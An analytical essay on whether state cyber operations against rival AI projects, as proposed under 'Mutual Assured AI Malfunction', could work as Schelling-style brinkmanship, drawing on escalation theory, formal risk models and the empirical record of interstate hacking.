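# Cyber operations as instruments of brinkmanship in AI rivalry

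## Cyber operations, escalation and the proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt, corrupt or destroy another party's systems or data. Governments have run them against each other for decades, mostly to steal information and occasionally to cause damage. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a new target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, chiefly by cyber means, and that this expectation will deter states from trying. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

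The argument is about coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to change what a rival chooses to do. A state may want to keep its rival from starting something (deterrence) or to make it stop or undo something (compellence). In brinkmanship, which the strategist Thomas Schelling analysed in the 1960s, one side pursues either aim by deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls and that ends if the other side yields. Whether cyber sabotage could create that kind of pressure, or would stay a contained and mostly secret contest, depends on what hackers can do inside a network and how governments react when they find them there.

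### What a cyber operation requires

An attacker needs access to the target system, a weakness to exploit and a tool that does the intended job. Access can come from a stolen password, a deceptive email, a supplier whose software the target already trusts, or an employee whom the attacker has recruited or blackmailed. If the important machines are not connected to the internet, someone has to carry the code in. The weakness is often a software flaw. Attackers prize the "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A defender can shut an intruder out overnight by updating software or replacing a server, sometimes without ever noticing the intrusion.

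Spies can often use general-purpose tools, because copying files works much the same way on most networks. Cyber sabotage, an operation meant to damage or degrade what a system does, usually takes more work. Wiping disks is fairly simple, but to overheat a data centre, an attacker has to know which controllers run the cooling, what commands they accept and which alarms or automatic cut-offs the attack would trigger. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, is the best-known tool built for one kind of installation, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as their precedent for covert sabotage of AI.

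Much of the preparation for sabotage is espionage, and both can begin with the same intrusion. An intruder who reads the messages of an AI company's engineers learns how the company trains its models, and the account used to read them may also permit changes to the training code. The intruder can copy what is useful and leave, keep hidden access to disrupt the network later (which specialists call prepositioning), or start doing damage immediately. A defender who discovers the intrusion early sees much the same foothold in each case and has to guess its purpose.

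The defender also faces the problem of attribution, which means working out who carried out the operation and being able to show it. A government may well identify the culprit through its own spying but be unable to prove it in public without exposing its sources.

### Kinds of escalation

The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. A minor act can therefore be escalation, even though some increases in violence are not. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target simply because they suited the job. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles before in that conflict, saw their use as a major escalation.

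Sometimes nobody can say where a government's red line is because the government has not yet decided. RAND's analysts doubted that American leaders knew how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of US satellites. Governments probably have not decided how they would respond to sabotage of a large AI training run either, because there is so little precedent for it.

Escalation is deliberate when a state knows or suspects that its action will cross a line and goes ahead anyway. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple Britain's war economy, and the United States entered the war much sooner than Berlin had expected. *Dangerous Thresholds* divides such acts by motive into instrumental escalation, which is meant to bring a direct gain such as a better chance of winning, and suggestive escalation, which is meant to warn the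 opponent of what may follow if it does not give way.

Inadvertent escalation also comes from a deliberate act, but the side taking it does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Washington had considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility, while Beijing had tried to warn that it would fight, but its signals were too subtle. China sent in its army, and two more years of attrition followed.

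Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz. The nearest equivalent in cyber conflict is malware that spreads beyond its target.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but not inadvertent escalation, where the other side does not realise that it is making a choice. A state can help prevent that kind by explaining in advance which actions it would treat as escalation. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and discipline. RAND's analysts point out that these remedies can also conflict. Measures meant to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, and a state that works hard to reassure its rival may reveal how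 little it wants a fight, which tempts the rival to push further.

Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's version, from 1965, had 44 rungs. *Dangerous Thresholds* accepts the image as a first approximation but raises two objections. First, it is often unclear which of two dissimilar acts ranks higher, and cyberattacks are hard to rank because they can intensify a conflict, widen it and loosen its political restraints at the same time. Second, climbing a ladder takes deliberate effort, whereas states can escalate without meaning to and usually find it easier to escalate than to come back. The study instead compares escalation to people crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

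### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when their paper came out in March 2025. They modelled the name MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

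Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that is behind to sabotage a rival's project before it achieves superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI far superior to people in almost all mental work. They argue that the state that is behind would lose whether or not the rival kept control of the system. If the rival lost control, everyone's survival would be in danger. If it kept control, it could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It could, for example, track the submarines and mobile launchers on which other states' nuclear deterrents depend, or build a missile defence good enough to neutralise those deterrents.

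The possible speed of AI progress adds to the pressure to sabotage rival projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developer makes 10,000 copies and sets them to work designing their successors. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A government that saw a rival begin such an "intelligence recursion" might reasonably conclude that it would soon lose its chance to interfere.

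They also place little hope in a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the hazardous capabilities it would rule out and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. As a precedent for preventive action, they mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The example can also support restraint, since the United States did not go ahead.

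Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the available methods on an escalation ladder of their own. The first rung is espionage, in which intelligence services read developers' workplace messages and get into their devices to learn what a project is doing and where it is vulnerable. The second is covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them under extortion, tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Hackers make chips fail more often, or quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. The ladder also places the theft of weights on this rung, which is slightly odd because theft leaves the victim's project running.

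If subtle methods achieve too little, a state can move to overt cyberattacks, which the victim can recognise as attacks. It can delete code, or remotely attack a data centre's cooling system or nearby power plants. The next step is physical strikes on data centres or the plants that power them. The last step is broader hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

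This scheme relies mainly on cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and advise states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid resorting to them. Missiles serve mainly as a background threat. No one can at present defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and a buried one could take three to five times as long to build, with total spending of several hundred billion dollars. A state therefore cannot protect its project by securing its networks alone.

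The three write confidently that an attacker needs only one zero-day in Slack, a workplace messaging program, or in the iPhone to spy on projects at most AI companies. That may be right, but it does not show that reliable sabotage is equally easy, since an attacker has to learn a lot about a particular system before damaging it in a controlled way. The three do identify one real advantage for the saboteur, which is that engineers may put the damage down to bad luck, because training runs vary by chance and their results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

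Because of this cover, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some attacks could severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". Yet they also want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder to one another and to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and escalates needlessly. A government can be both covert and clear up to a point, by announcing a policy of sabotage while hiding individual attacks. But a victim that cannot tell an attack from a software bug also cannot tell how far the conflict has escalated. A hidden attack may succeed as instrumental escalation by delaying the project several months, but its value as a signal is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that the difficulty of attributing AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure raises the risk of escalation between great powers. That warning seems to apply to attacks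 on data centres too.

They seem to recognise that communication is the hard part. In a table of AI problems, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as "tame", meaning well defined and open to ordinary technical work. They class defining thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked" problems, which have no fixed solution. Their advice for keeping the standoff stable draws on Cold War practice and includes inspections, so that a state can distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Much of this would reduce inadvertent escalation, but they give less attention to accidents. Building data centres in remote places would keep cities away from attacks, but the advice does not deal with malware that escapes into other networks.

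The proposal drew criticism within months. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubted that it would stay stable unless rivals could both see and sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counted escalation as a substantial drawback of such deterrence, though one that an unrestrained race would also have.

### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two states that MAIM chiefly concerns, have been on better terms in 2026 than the theory might suggest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a trade truce running to 10 January 2027, but also fresh friction over US restrictions on advanced AI chips. In September the two governments agreed to hold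 a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the channel as a way for each side to warn of serious incidents involving its own models, which does not obviously include suspected sabotage by the other. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Meanwhile, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advised the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people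 across a wide variety of tasks. It gave this advice even though it doubted that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance and judged that AGI, while rising among Beijing's priorities, is not yet the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley.

A government that decided to intervene would probably begin with cyber operations, and its rival would have to judge how much to fear them. The rival might fear even a small intrusion because lines are unclear on both sides, accidents can happen, and the conflict could escalate to missile strikes. But it might also notice that governments turn to hacking because they expect it to stay quiet, and conclude that it would lose little more than some months of work. It is an open question whether cyber operations frighten a rival because they could escalate out of control, or whether governments can use them because that would not happen.

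## What makes a threat brinkmanship, and whether a cyberattack can be one

The theory of brinkmanship grew out of a problem with nuclear threats. Under mutual assured destruction, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because doing so would be suicidal, but each still wanted to pressure the other. Thomas Schelling worked out how a government that would never choose catastrophe could still threaten its rival with it, by taking steps that made catastrophe more likely.

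### The threat that leaves something to chance

Threats usually work best when they sound certain. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a government which says only that it may retaliate admits that it still has a choice, so its opponent can guess that it will prefer not to hurt itself. Schelling found an exception in threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control: "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Chance can come from a false alarm, a panicking officer, an ally or a misread move. It can also come from ordinary government decision-making. In a crisis, a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are ready and who holds delegated authority, so even a cool-headed government cannot say exactly what it will do.

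Schelling's simplest illustration is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes credible, because the boat may tip over even though neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this tactic brinkmanship.

A limited war causes direct harm, such as casualties and lost territory, and also raises the risk of general war for both sides. A small Western force sent to Berlin might therefore have deterred the Soviet Union even if it was bound to lose the battle. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling went further and called raising this risk a main consequence of limited war and potentially a main purpose of it. By the same reasoning, a cyberattack that did little damage could still frighten a government if it made war more likely.

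Schelling also explains why compellence is harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter an advance can often stand in the way and leave the next move to its opponent. To compel an opponent to stop something, a state usually has to start hurting both sides and keep going until the opponent gives in. MAIM would need compellence whenever the rival's AI project was already under way.

Schelling offered little evidence that events slip out of control like this. The political scientist Robert Powell acknowledges the gap in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), but thinks that later research on nuclear accidents and command systems has done much to fill it. He also draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1985 study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side deliberately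 choosing it, and that they consciously used this risk to influence Soviet choices. Yet in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), Trachtenberg objected that the theory of inadvertent war rests heavily on one reading of July 1914. Both points could be right, because officials may fear losing control, and give way because of that fear, even if wars seldom start by accident.

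### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose a state is training a powerful AI system, and a rival creates a risk of disaster that will last until the training stops. If the state carries on and escapes disaster, it gains V. If disaster strikes, which happens with probability p, it loses D. If it stops, it loses L. On average, carrying on is worth (1 − p)V − pD, while stopping is worth −L. The state does better by carrying on as long as

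p < (V + L) / (V + D).

Powell uses the same formula with different letters and calls the limit a state's resolve, meaning the largest risk of disaster it would run to prevail. Strategists also call this idea "critical risk". Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) had already presented a mathematical model of crises based on it, and Powell developed the approach in a 1990 book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*.

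Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 10 and D is 90. If the state loses nothing by stopping, its limit is 10/100, or 10%. If it loses 40 by stopping, its limit is 50/100, or 50%. The prize and the disaster are the same in both cases, but the state tolerates five times the risk in the second because it would lose more by giving in.

A state that expects to fall behind for a year might be like the one with the 10% limit. One that expects lasting subordination would be more like the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues' warning of a "strategic monopoly" gives a leading state good reason to expect that. If it came to see stopping as no better than the disaster, L would equal D and the limit would be 100%, so no risk of disaster, however high, would make it stop. This is why Powell says brinkmanship requires both sides to see some outcome as worse than giving in.

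The same formula gives the threatener's limit. Suppose that the threatener also values success at 10 and disaster at −90, and that it values backing down at −20. It will then accept a risk of disaster of up to 30%. It can therefore outlast a target whose limit is 10%, but it will back down first against a target whose limit is 50%, and a target that knows this can wait for it to do so.

The threatener could respond by reducing what the target would lose by surrendering. If it offered to pause its own AI project under inspection, for example, the target's loss from stopping might fall from 40 to 10. The target's limit would then drop to 20%, and the threat could work. In this case, reassurance would help the threatener more than another attack. But the threatener also fears subordination. If both governments believe that second place in AI is intolerable, both limits rise, and either may hold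 on until the risk is very high.

In the chapter *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, Schelling shows that the best threat usually carries barely enough risk to move the target. His formula for that minimum, 1/(1 + X), is the one above with L set to zero and the target's gain set to 1, so X is the size of the disaster relative to the gain. When X is 9, the minimum is again 10%.

Stopping there makes sense because a threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The message may not get through, or the threatener may have misjudged what the target wants. Take a threatener that would gain 1 from success, lose 9 in a disaster and lose nothing by keeping quiet. If there is a 30% chance that the threat will fail regardless, then by Schelling's calculation it is worthwhile only if it carries a risk below about 26%. If the chance of failure is 50%, the ceiling falls to about 11%. Once the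 chance of failure passes roughly 53%, any threat large enough to move the target is too dangerous to make. Governments know little about how much their rivals value particular AI projects, so this could be a serious obstacle.

### What a single calculation leaves out

The formula describes one decision about a known risk. In a real crisis, each side also has to guess how long the other will hold out. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the amount of risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis continues until the lower bidder quits.

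So a state that knows it is less resolute should not bid, since it would run a risk and lose anyway. Crises happen when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side has some reason to expect the other to back down. As the crisis continues and neither does, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought.

This uncertainty makes states much more cautious than the simple formula suggests. Powell calculates a case in which each side believes there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10% or less. A state with a limit of 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that guaranteed victory, but holding on a little longer only improves its chances, while the danger keeps growing. The worked example therefore shows the most risk a state would take, and a much smaller risk may make it back down.

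The time left in a project also matters. Schelling imagines a threat that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of enormous disaster each week until the target complies. A training run with 20 weeks to go would face a total risk of about 18%, enough to stop a developer whose limit was 10%. With five weeks to go, the total would be less than 5%, and only the risk ahead should affect the developer's choice. To push that risk past 10%, the threatener would have to raise the weekly risk to a little over 2%. A constant weekly risk is therefore less of a deterrent as a project nears completion, when the threatener is likely to be most desperate.

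Powell's model holds the stakes constant throughout a crisis and assumes that neither side can change how fast the risk grows. Neither simplification fits an AI race very well. A sudden advance in a training run could, within days, raise both what a state would gain by winning and what it would lose by stopping, and a state's choice of cyber operation would partly determine how fast the risk grows. The model also leaves out repeated disputes, in which a state may refuse a modest demand because it expects a larger one to follow.

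Military strength hardly mattered in the older accounts, but leaders in some crises seem to have had to choose between using more force and keeping the risk down. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this trade-off to his earlier model. In the new version, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. When additional force raises the risk more steeply, fighting at high levels of violence becomes less likely and fighting at lower levels more likely. If this carries over to AI, fear of war would push states away from attacks on data centres and towards small intrusions, which may be too mild to change anyone's mind.

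In the model in Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the chance of accidental nuclear war grows with the length of a conventional conflict, and evenly matched opponents fight for longer. Leaving nuclear war aside, a conflict between equals lasts nearly three times as long as one in which the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning. States that fear escalation may therefore strike harder to finish quickly, as Schram suggests the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. A state worried about a drawn-out sabotage contest could likewise prefer one crippling blow to a series of measured ones. The added risk of nuclear war can also make a defender less willing to fight. Schram mentions cyber operations only in passing, citing research suggesting that states' responses to cyber capabilities and vulnerabilities may make accidental escalation more likely.

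### Four conditions

A threat works as brinkmanship only if both sides share the risk. If only the target can be harmed, the threat is ordinary punishment. Both sides also have to perceive the risk, although Schelling notes that a danger can deter an opponent even if the government creating it has not noticed it, but a target unaware of the danger has no reason to give way.

The threatener must be able to raise the risk in steps. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun speeds up and threatens to crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because the danger rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could only threaten suicide.

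Finally, the risk has to fall when the target yields. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. The box runs until the opponent meets the owner's demands, and the owner cannot switch it off. If the wheel kept spinning after the opponent gave in, the opponent would have no reason to give in. Even a well-designed threat may lead to disaster before the target can yield, because the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood what the driver wants.

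These conditions exclude some threats that resemble brinkmanship. Suppose a state threatens to shut down a data centre if a training run continues, and can do so without much danger to itself. Its rival has to judge whether the state means it, whereas in brinkmanship the rival has to judge whether either government could stop what had begun. Vagueness alone does not make a threat brinkmanship either. If a government says that it might sabotage a project but keeps control of the decision, the rival may reasonably conclude that it would rather not.

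Sabotage that only delays a project is different again, because it does not need the target to change its mind. A corrupted training run sets the developer back three months whether or not the developer feels threatened. The prospect of endless delays could still persuade a government to give up, but that would be a more controlled form of coercion than brinkmanship. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, argues that such threats can work when a state has a military option that succeeds without escalating further than it wants. A state using this approach tries to limit the risk of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues seem closer to this approach than to Schelling's when they praise sabotage that would cause little diplomatic fallout.

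Brinkmanship also differs from recklessness, although scholars have sometimes confused the two. The political scientist Richard Betts, for instance, described Schelling's strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach". Powell replies that states in the model raise the risk reluctantly, and only because backing down looks even worse. A reckless state, by contrast, may create a danger without making any demand, or a danger that the other side cannot end by complying.

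### Three imagined operations

A cyber operation against a rival's AI project could take different forms. Hackers could secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They could release self-spreading code into cloud software that both the rival and much of the rest of the world use. Or a government could announce that it has shut down one of the rival's data centres and will keep it shut until training stops.

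| | Secret corruption of a training run | Self-spreading attack on shared cloud software | Announced shutdown of one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both sides share the risk? | Possibly, if the victim finds out and retaliates | Yes | Only if the response could get out of hand |
| Do both sides perceive it? | No | Yes, once the damage appears | Yes |
| Can the attacker raise it in steps? | Not in a way the victim would notice | Hardly, after release | Yes |
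| Does it fall if the target yields? | No, because the target has received no demand | Only if someone can stop the code | Yes |

Secretly corrupting a rival's training run is sabotage but not brinkmanship. It may well carry a shared risk, since the victim could discover it at a tense moment and retaliate, or could use a damaged model in an important system. But engineers who suspect a software bug will restart the run, and their government will not know there is anything to concede.

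The attack on cloud software looks most like Schelling's box, because the attacker does not know how far it will spread. Hospitals and banks in the attacker's own country may depend on the same software. Yet the attacker takes most of the risk at once, by releasing the code, which keeps spreading even if the target then halts its training run.

A built-in stop command would solve part of this problem, but the target would know that the attacker could end the danger at any time. It might hold out in the hope that the attacker, whose own hospitals were failing, would use the command first. Schelling's box avoids this because it switches off only when the opponent complies. To do the same, an attacker would have to build malware that could reliably detect whether a rival had stopped training an AI system, and the rival would have to believe that it worked. Unless both conditions are met, releasing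 the code is closer to recklessness than to brinkmanship, though threatening to release it might have some effect beforehand.

The announced shutdown fits best. The target knows who is responsible and what they want, and the attacker can shut down a second data centre or restore the first. The shared risk is doubtful, because the attacker controls the shutdown and the direct damage falls on the target. The operation becomes brinkmanship only if both governments think it could start a chain of retaliation that neither could be sure of stopping. It would then work as the small force sent to Berlin did, by making war more likely.

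It is hard to say how likely a cyber operation is to lead to war. Schelling warned against taking comfort from past luck, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. A long record is better evidence, though. If each serious cyber operation carried even a 1% risk of war, the chance of 500 operations passing without a war would be less than 1%. A government that has seen decades of hacking without a war may think that one more shutdown adds very little danger, unless it believes that an attack on its most important AI project would be a different kind of event.

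## The argument that cyberattacks are poor tools of escalation

In 2017, US intelligence and defence leaders warned the Senate that a crisis between countries with strong cyber capabilities could escalate quickly, because each side would want to strike first. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard (who now publishes as Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan asked why this had not happened. They observed that rival states had hacked each other for years and that most of these exchanges had been no more than a nuisance. They thought this was largely because of the nature of cyber operations. If they are right, one more intrusion is unlikely to start a chain of retaliation that neither government can stop, so cyber sabotage would usually lack the shared risk that brinkmanship needs.

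### Why retaliation tends to stall

A government that wants to answer a cyberattack with a bigger one may have nothing suitable to use. A bomb that can destroy an aircraft hangar can also destroy a factory, whereas malware that stops one system may do nothing to another that runs a newer version of the same software. The networks that control a country's most important installations often have no internet connection, so an attacker may need an agent on site, which is expensive and dangerous. The attacker could instead tamper with equipment before delivery, but without knowing whether the target will ever use it.

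Access is also short-lived. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, while a guided bomb stays useful for five years or more. After each exchange of attacks, both sides patch their systems and remove intruders, so the next attack takes longer to prepare. Borghard and Lonergan think these delays make crises safer because they give leaders time to calm down, talk to the other side and consider other options.

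They anticipate the objection that states can prepare in advance, as Russia seems to have done by planting malware in US infrastructure. They reply that defenders may find the hidden access before a crisis begins, and that even a state with good access at the start will struggle to replace it over several rounds. This is persuasive about long exchanges but less so about the first attack. A state planning to sabotage a rival's AI project could choose its moment and spend a year preparing, while the victim would have to improvise. The shortage of ready tools therefore limits the victim's ability to reply in kind much more than it limits the saboteur.

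Even a well-prepared cyberattack may do too little harm to escalate a conflict. In 2015, hackers cut power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but only for several hours. The NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, and no government treated it as an act of war. As of 2019, Borghard and Lonergan knew of no report that a cyberattack had directly killed anyone. They use Hurricane Sandy as a worst case. In 2012, it left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power, some for weeks, and the outages caused about 50 of the storm's 159 deaths. They reason that a cyberattack causing similar outages might kill about as many people, far fewer than even a limited military campaign could.

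The hurricane comparison is a reasonable guide to physical harm but a poor guide to political reaction, because states cannot retaliate against a storm. A death toll also would not measure a state's loss if sabotage ended its lead in AI. Borghard and Lonergan accept that two governments may judge the same damage differently. They think better communication could reduce this danger, and cite a 2013 agreement under which the United States and Russia use their nuclear risk reduction centre to discuss cyber incidents.

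Even a state with a good cyber option has to weigh what it would lose by using it. An attack may expose the tool and the access it relied on, so the state cannot count on having either again. If the state was using the same access to read the target's files, it may lose that intelligence too. If it is retaliating, it also needs time to identify the culprit, and it may have to reveal sensitive sources to persuade its allies.

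How much these losses matter depends on timing. A state that is spying on a rival's AI laboratory from inside its systems has good reason not to sabotage them, because that might alert the engineers. But if the state learns that the rival is weeks away from a decisive advance, there may be little future intelligence worth protecting. Borghard and Lonergan concede that high stakes can reverse the calculation, and that fear of losing access may even encourage a state to use it early.

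The victim could instead reply with military force. Borghard and Lonergan think governments will rarely do this, because cyberattacks have not caused the kind of bloodshed that makes the public demand it. By 2019 they knew of two cases of military retaliation: a US drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. The conflict did not widen in either case, but neither target was a state with much ability to hit back.

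They also describe an exception, which they consider the main danger. When the stakes are high, a government that wants to escalate but lacks a good cyber option may turn to missiles or aircraft instead. The lack of good cyber options, which usually calms a conflict, could then make it worse.

The risk of escalation can depend heavily on the stakes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a victim has a suitable cyber response half the time, is willing to use it half the time, and does enough damage to provoke a reply in 40% of those cases. The chance that an attack leads to a further round is then 10%, and the chance of two further rounds is 1%. In a dispute that both governments considered vital, they would have prepared more access, be more willing to sacrifice it and be quicker to take offence. Each figure might then rise to 90%, which would make the chance of one further round about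 73% and of two about 53%. A long history without escalation in lower-stakes disputes would therefore be weak evidence about what would happen in a vital one.

### Coercion, and the Lonergans' later work

The features that make cyberattacks hard to use for escalation also make them hard to use as threats. According to *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017), a coercive threat requires the target to understand it, believe it, expect resistance to be worse than compliance, and trust that compliance will end the harm. Cyber threats have difficulty meeting the first two conditions. To make the threat clear and believable, a government might have to reveal what it can attack, and the target can then repair the weakness. Borghard and Lonergan were therefore sceptical that cyber operations could achieve much coercion by themselves.

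This complicates the announced shutdown of a data centre, which seemed the best suited to brinkmanship of the three imagined operations. An attacker that disables one data centre and threatens a second needs working access to both, but the first attack gives the owner strong reason to search the second. The attacker may therefore be able to raise the pressure only once. It could maintain several unrelated ways in, but each would need separate preparation and might fail without warning.

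Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, found further support in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where cyberattacks had played a negligible part at the time of writing. Lonergan thought this unsurprising because cyberattacks are much harder to use against strategically important targets than against companies or hospitals. The invasion is better evidence about the military usefulness of cyberattacks than about their role in escalation, since Russia had already sent in its army and had little need to frighten Ukraine with the prospect of war.

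In 2023 the two scholars, both now publishing as Lonergan, developed their argument in a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. They use detailed case studies to argue that cyberspace is less dangerous than people commonly think, and they also explore how cyber operations can help calm a crisis. But they identify a narrow route to inadvertent escalation. Conventional and nuclear forces depend on computer networks, so a government that finds an intruder in those networks may fear that its weapons will not work, even if the intruder has damaged nothing.

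The 2019 article focused on how little harm cyberattacks do, whereas in this later scenario the danger comes from what the intruder has reached. The exception would seem not to cover a data centre that trained only commercial AI, but it might cover one that ran military planning systems. A government might also come to regard a large AI project as essential to its future deterrent.

### The record from 2000 to 2016

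*The Myth of Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examines 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. It counts whole campaigns, so a single operation could involve thousands of intrusions. Most of the operations were espionage or minor disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. In about 15% of cases, the attacker tried to degrade or destroy part of the target's networks or operations.

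Only 11 of the 272 operations (4%) appeared to win even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacking state also used other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Only 89 victims (33%) responded with a cyber operation of their own within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. Of the other 35, 25 were American counterattacks after repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Responses were usually no more severe than the original attack, and some governments preferred sanctions or criminal charges.

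This is strong evidence that ordinary hacking seldom leads to war. If 272 similar and independent operations all passed without a war, the chance of war per operation is probably below about 1.1%, since any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no wars. But sabotage of a major AI project would resemble few of these operations. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 7% for the roughly 40 destructive or degrading operations alone, and about 45% if only five had threatened something the victim considered vital. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be tiny. Still, a target that would stop its training run at a 10% risk of disaster could not rule out that risk on the evidence of five cases.

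Valeriano and Jensen point out that many more operations surely remain secret. The true rate of retaliation could be lower than 33% if victims tolerated many of these hidden intrusions, or higher if they often counterattacked in secret. A war could hardly have gone unnoticed, though, so the missing data weakens the most important finding less.

A one-year window also misses slow reactions, and Russia's hacking and propaganda campaign around the 2016 US election may have provoked one. Washington first responded with sanctions, diplomacy and some cyber activity. In 2018 it changed its general approach. The Defense Department adopted a strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity "at its source", and in August President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch offensive operations, which a 2012 directive had required several agencies to vet carefully. Days before the midterm elections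 that November, Cyber Command knocked offline the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit.

The 2016 operation arguably escalated the conflict indirectly, by persuading the United States to loosen its own restraints. Borghard and Lonergan describe the 2018 strategy as a move away from earlier restraint in responding to Russian influence operations. They also mention Chinese theft of national security secrets, however, so attributing the whole change to Russia would be too simple. The immediate result was also mild, and they count the attack on the Internet Research Agency as early, limited evidence that the United States could act more aggressively without starting a spiral.

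Valeriano and Jensen reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought cyber conflict had stayed calm because governments mostly used it for spying and limited covert action, and they warned that a policy of striking first could cause the escalation that was absent from their data. The disagreement matters for MAIM, which would turn occasional sabotage into an expected practice between great powers. Even if a first act of sabotage drew no visible reply, the victim might give its hackers more freedom to attack the saboteur's AI projects.

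### Experiments and wargames

Researchers have used surveys and games to study cases too rare to appear in the historical record. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack. This supports the argument that cyberattacks rarely lead to military retaliation, because it suggests that people's reactions depend on the means of attack as well as the damage. But the experiment measured public opinion, and leaders with secret briefings and a rival to face may react differently.

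*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another survey experiment with similar results. Of 800 people recruited online, about 52% chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% favoured escalating with offensive cyber operations.

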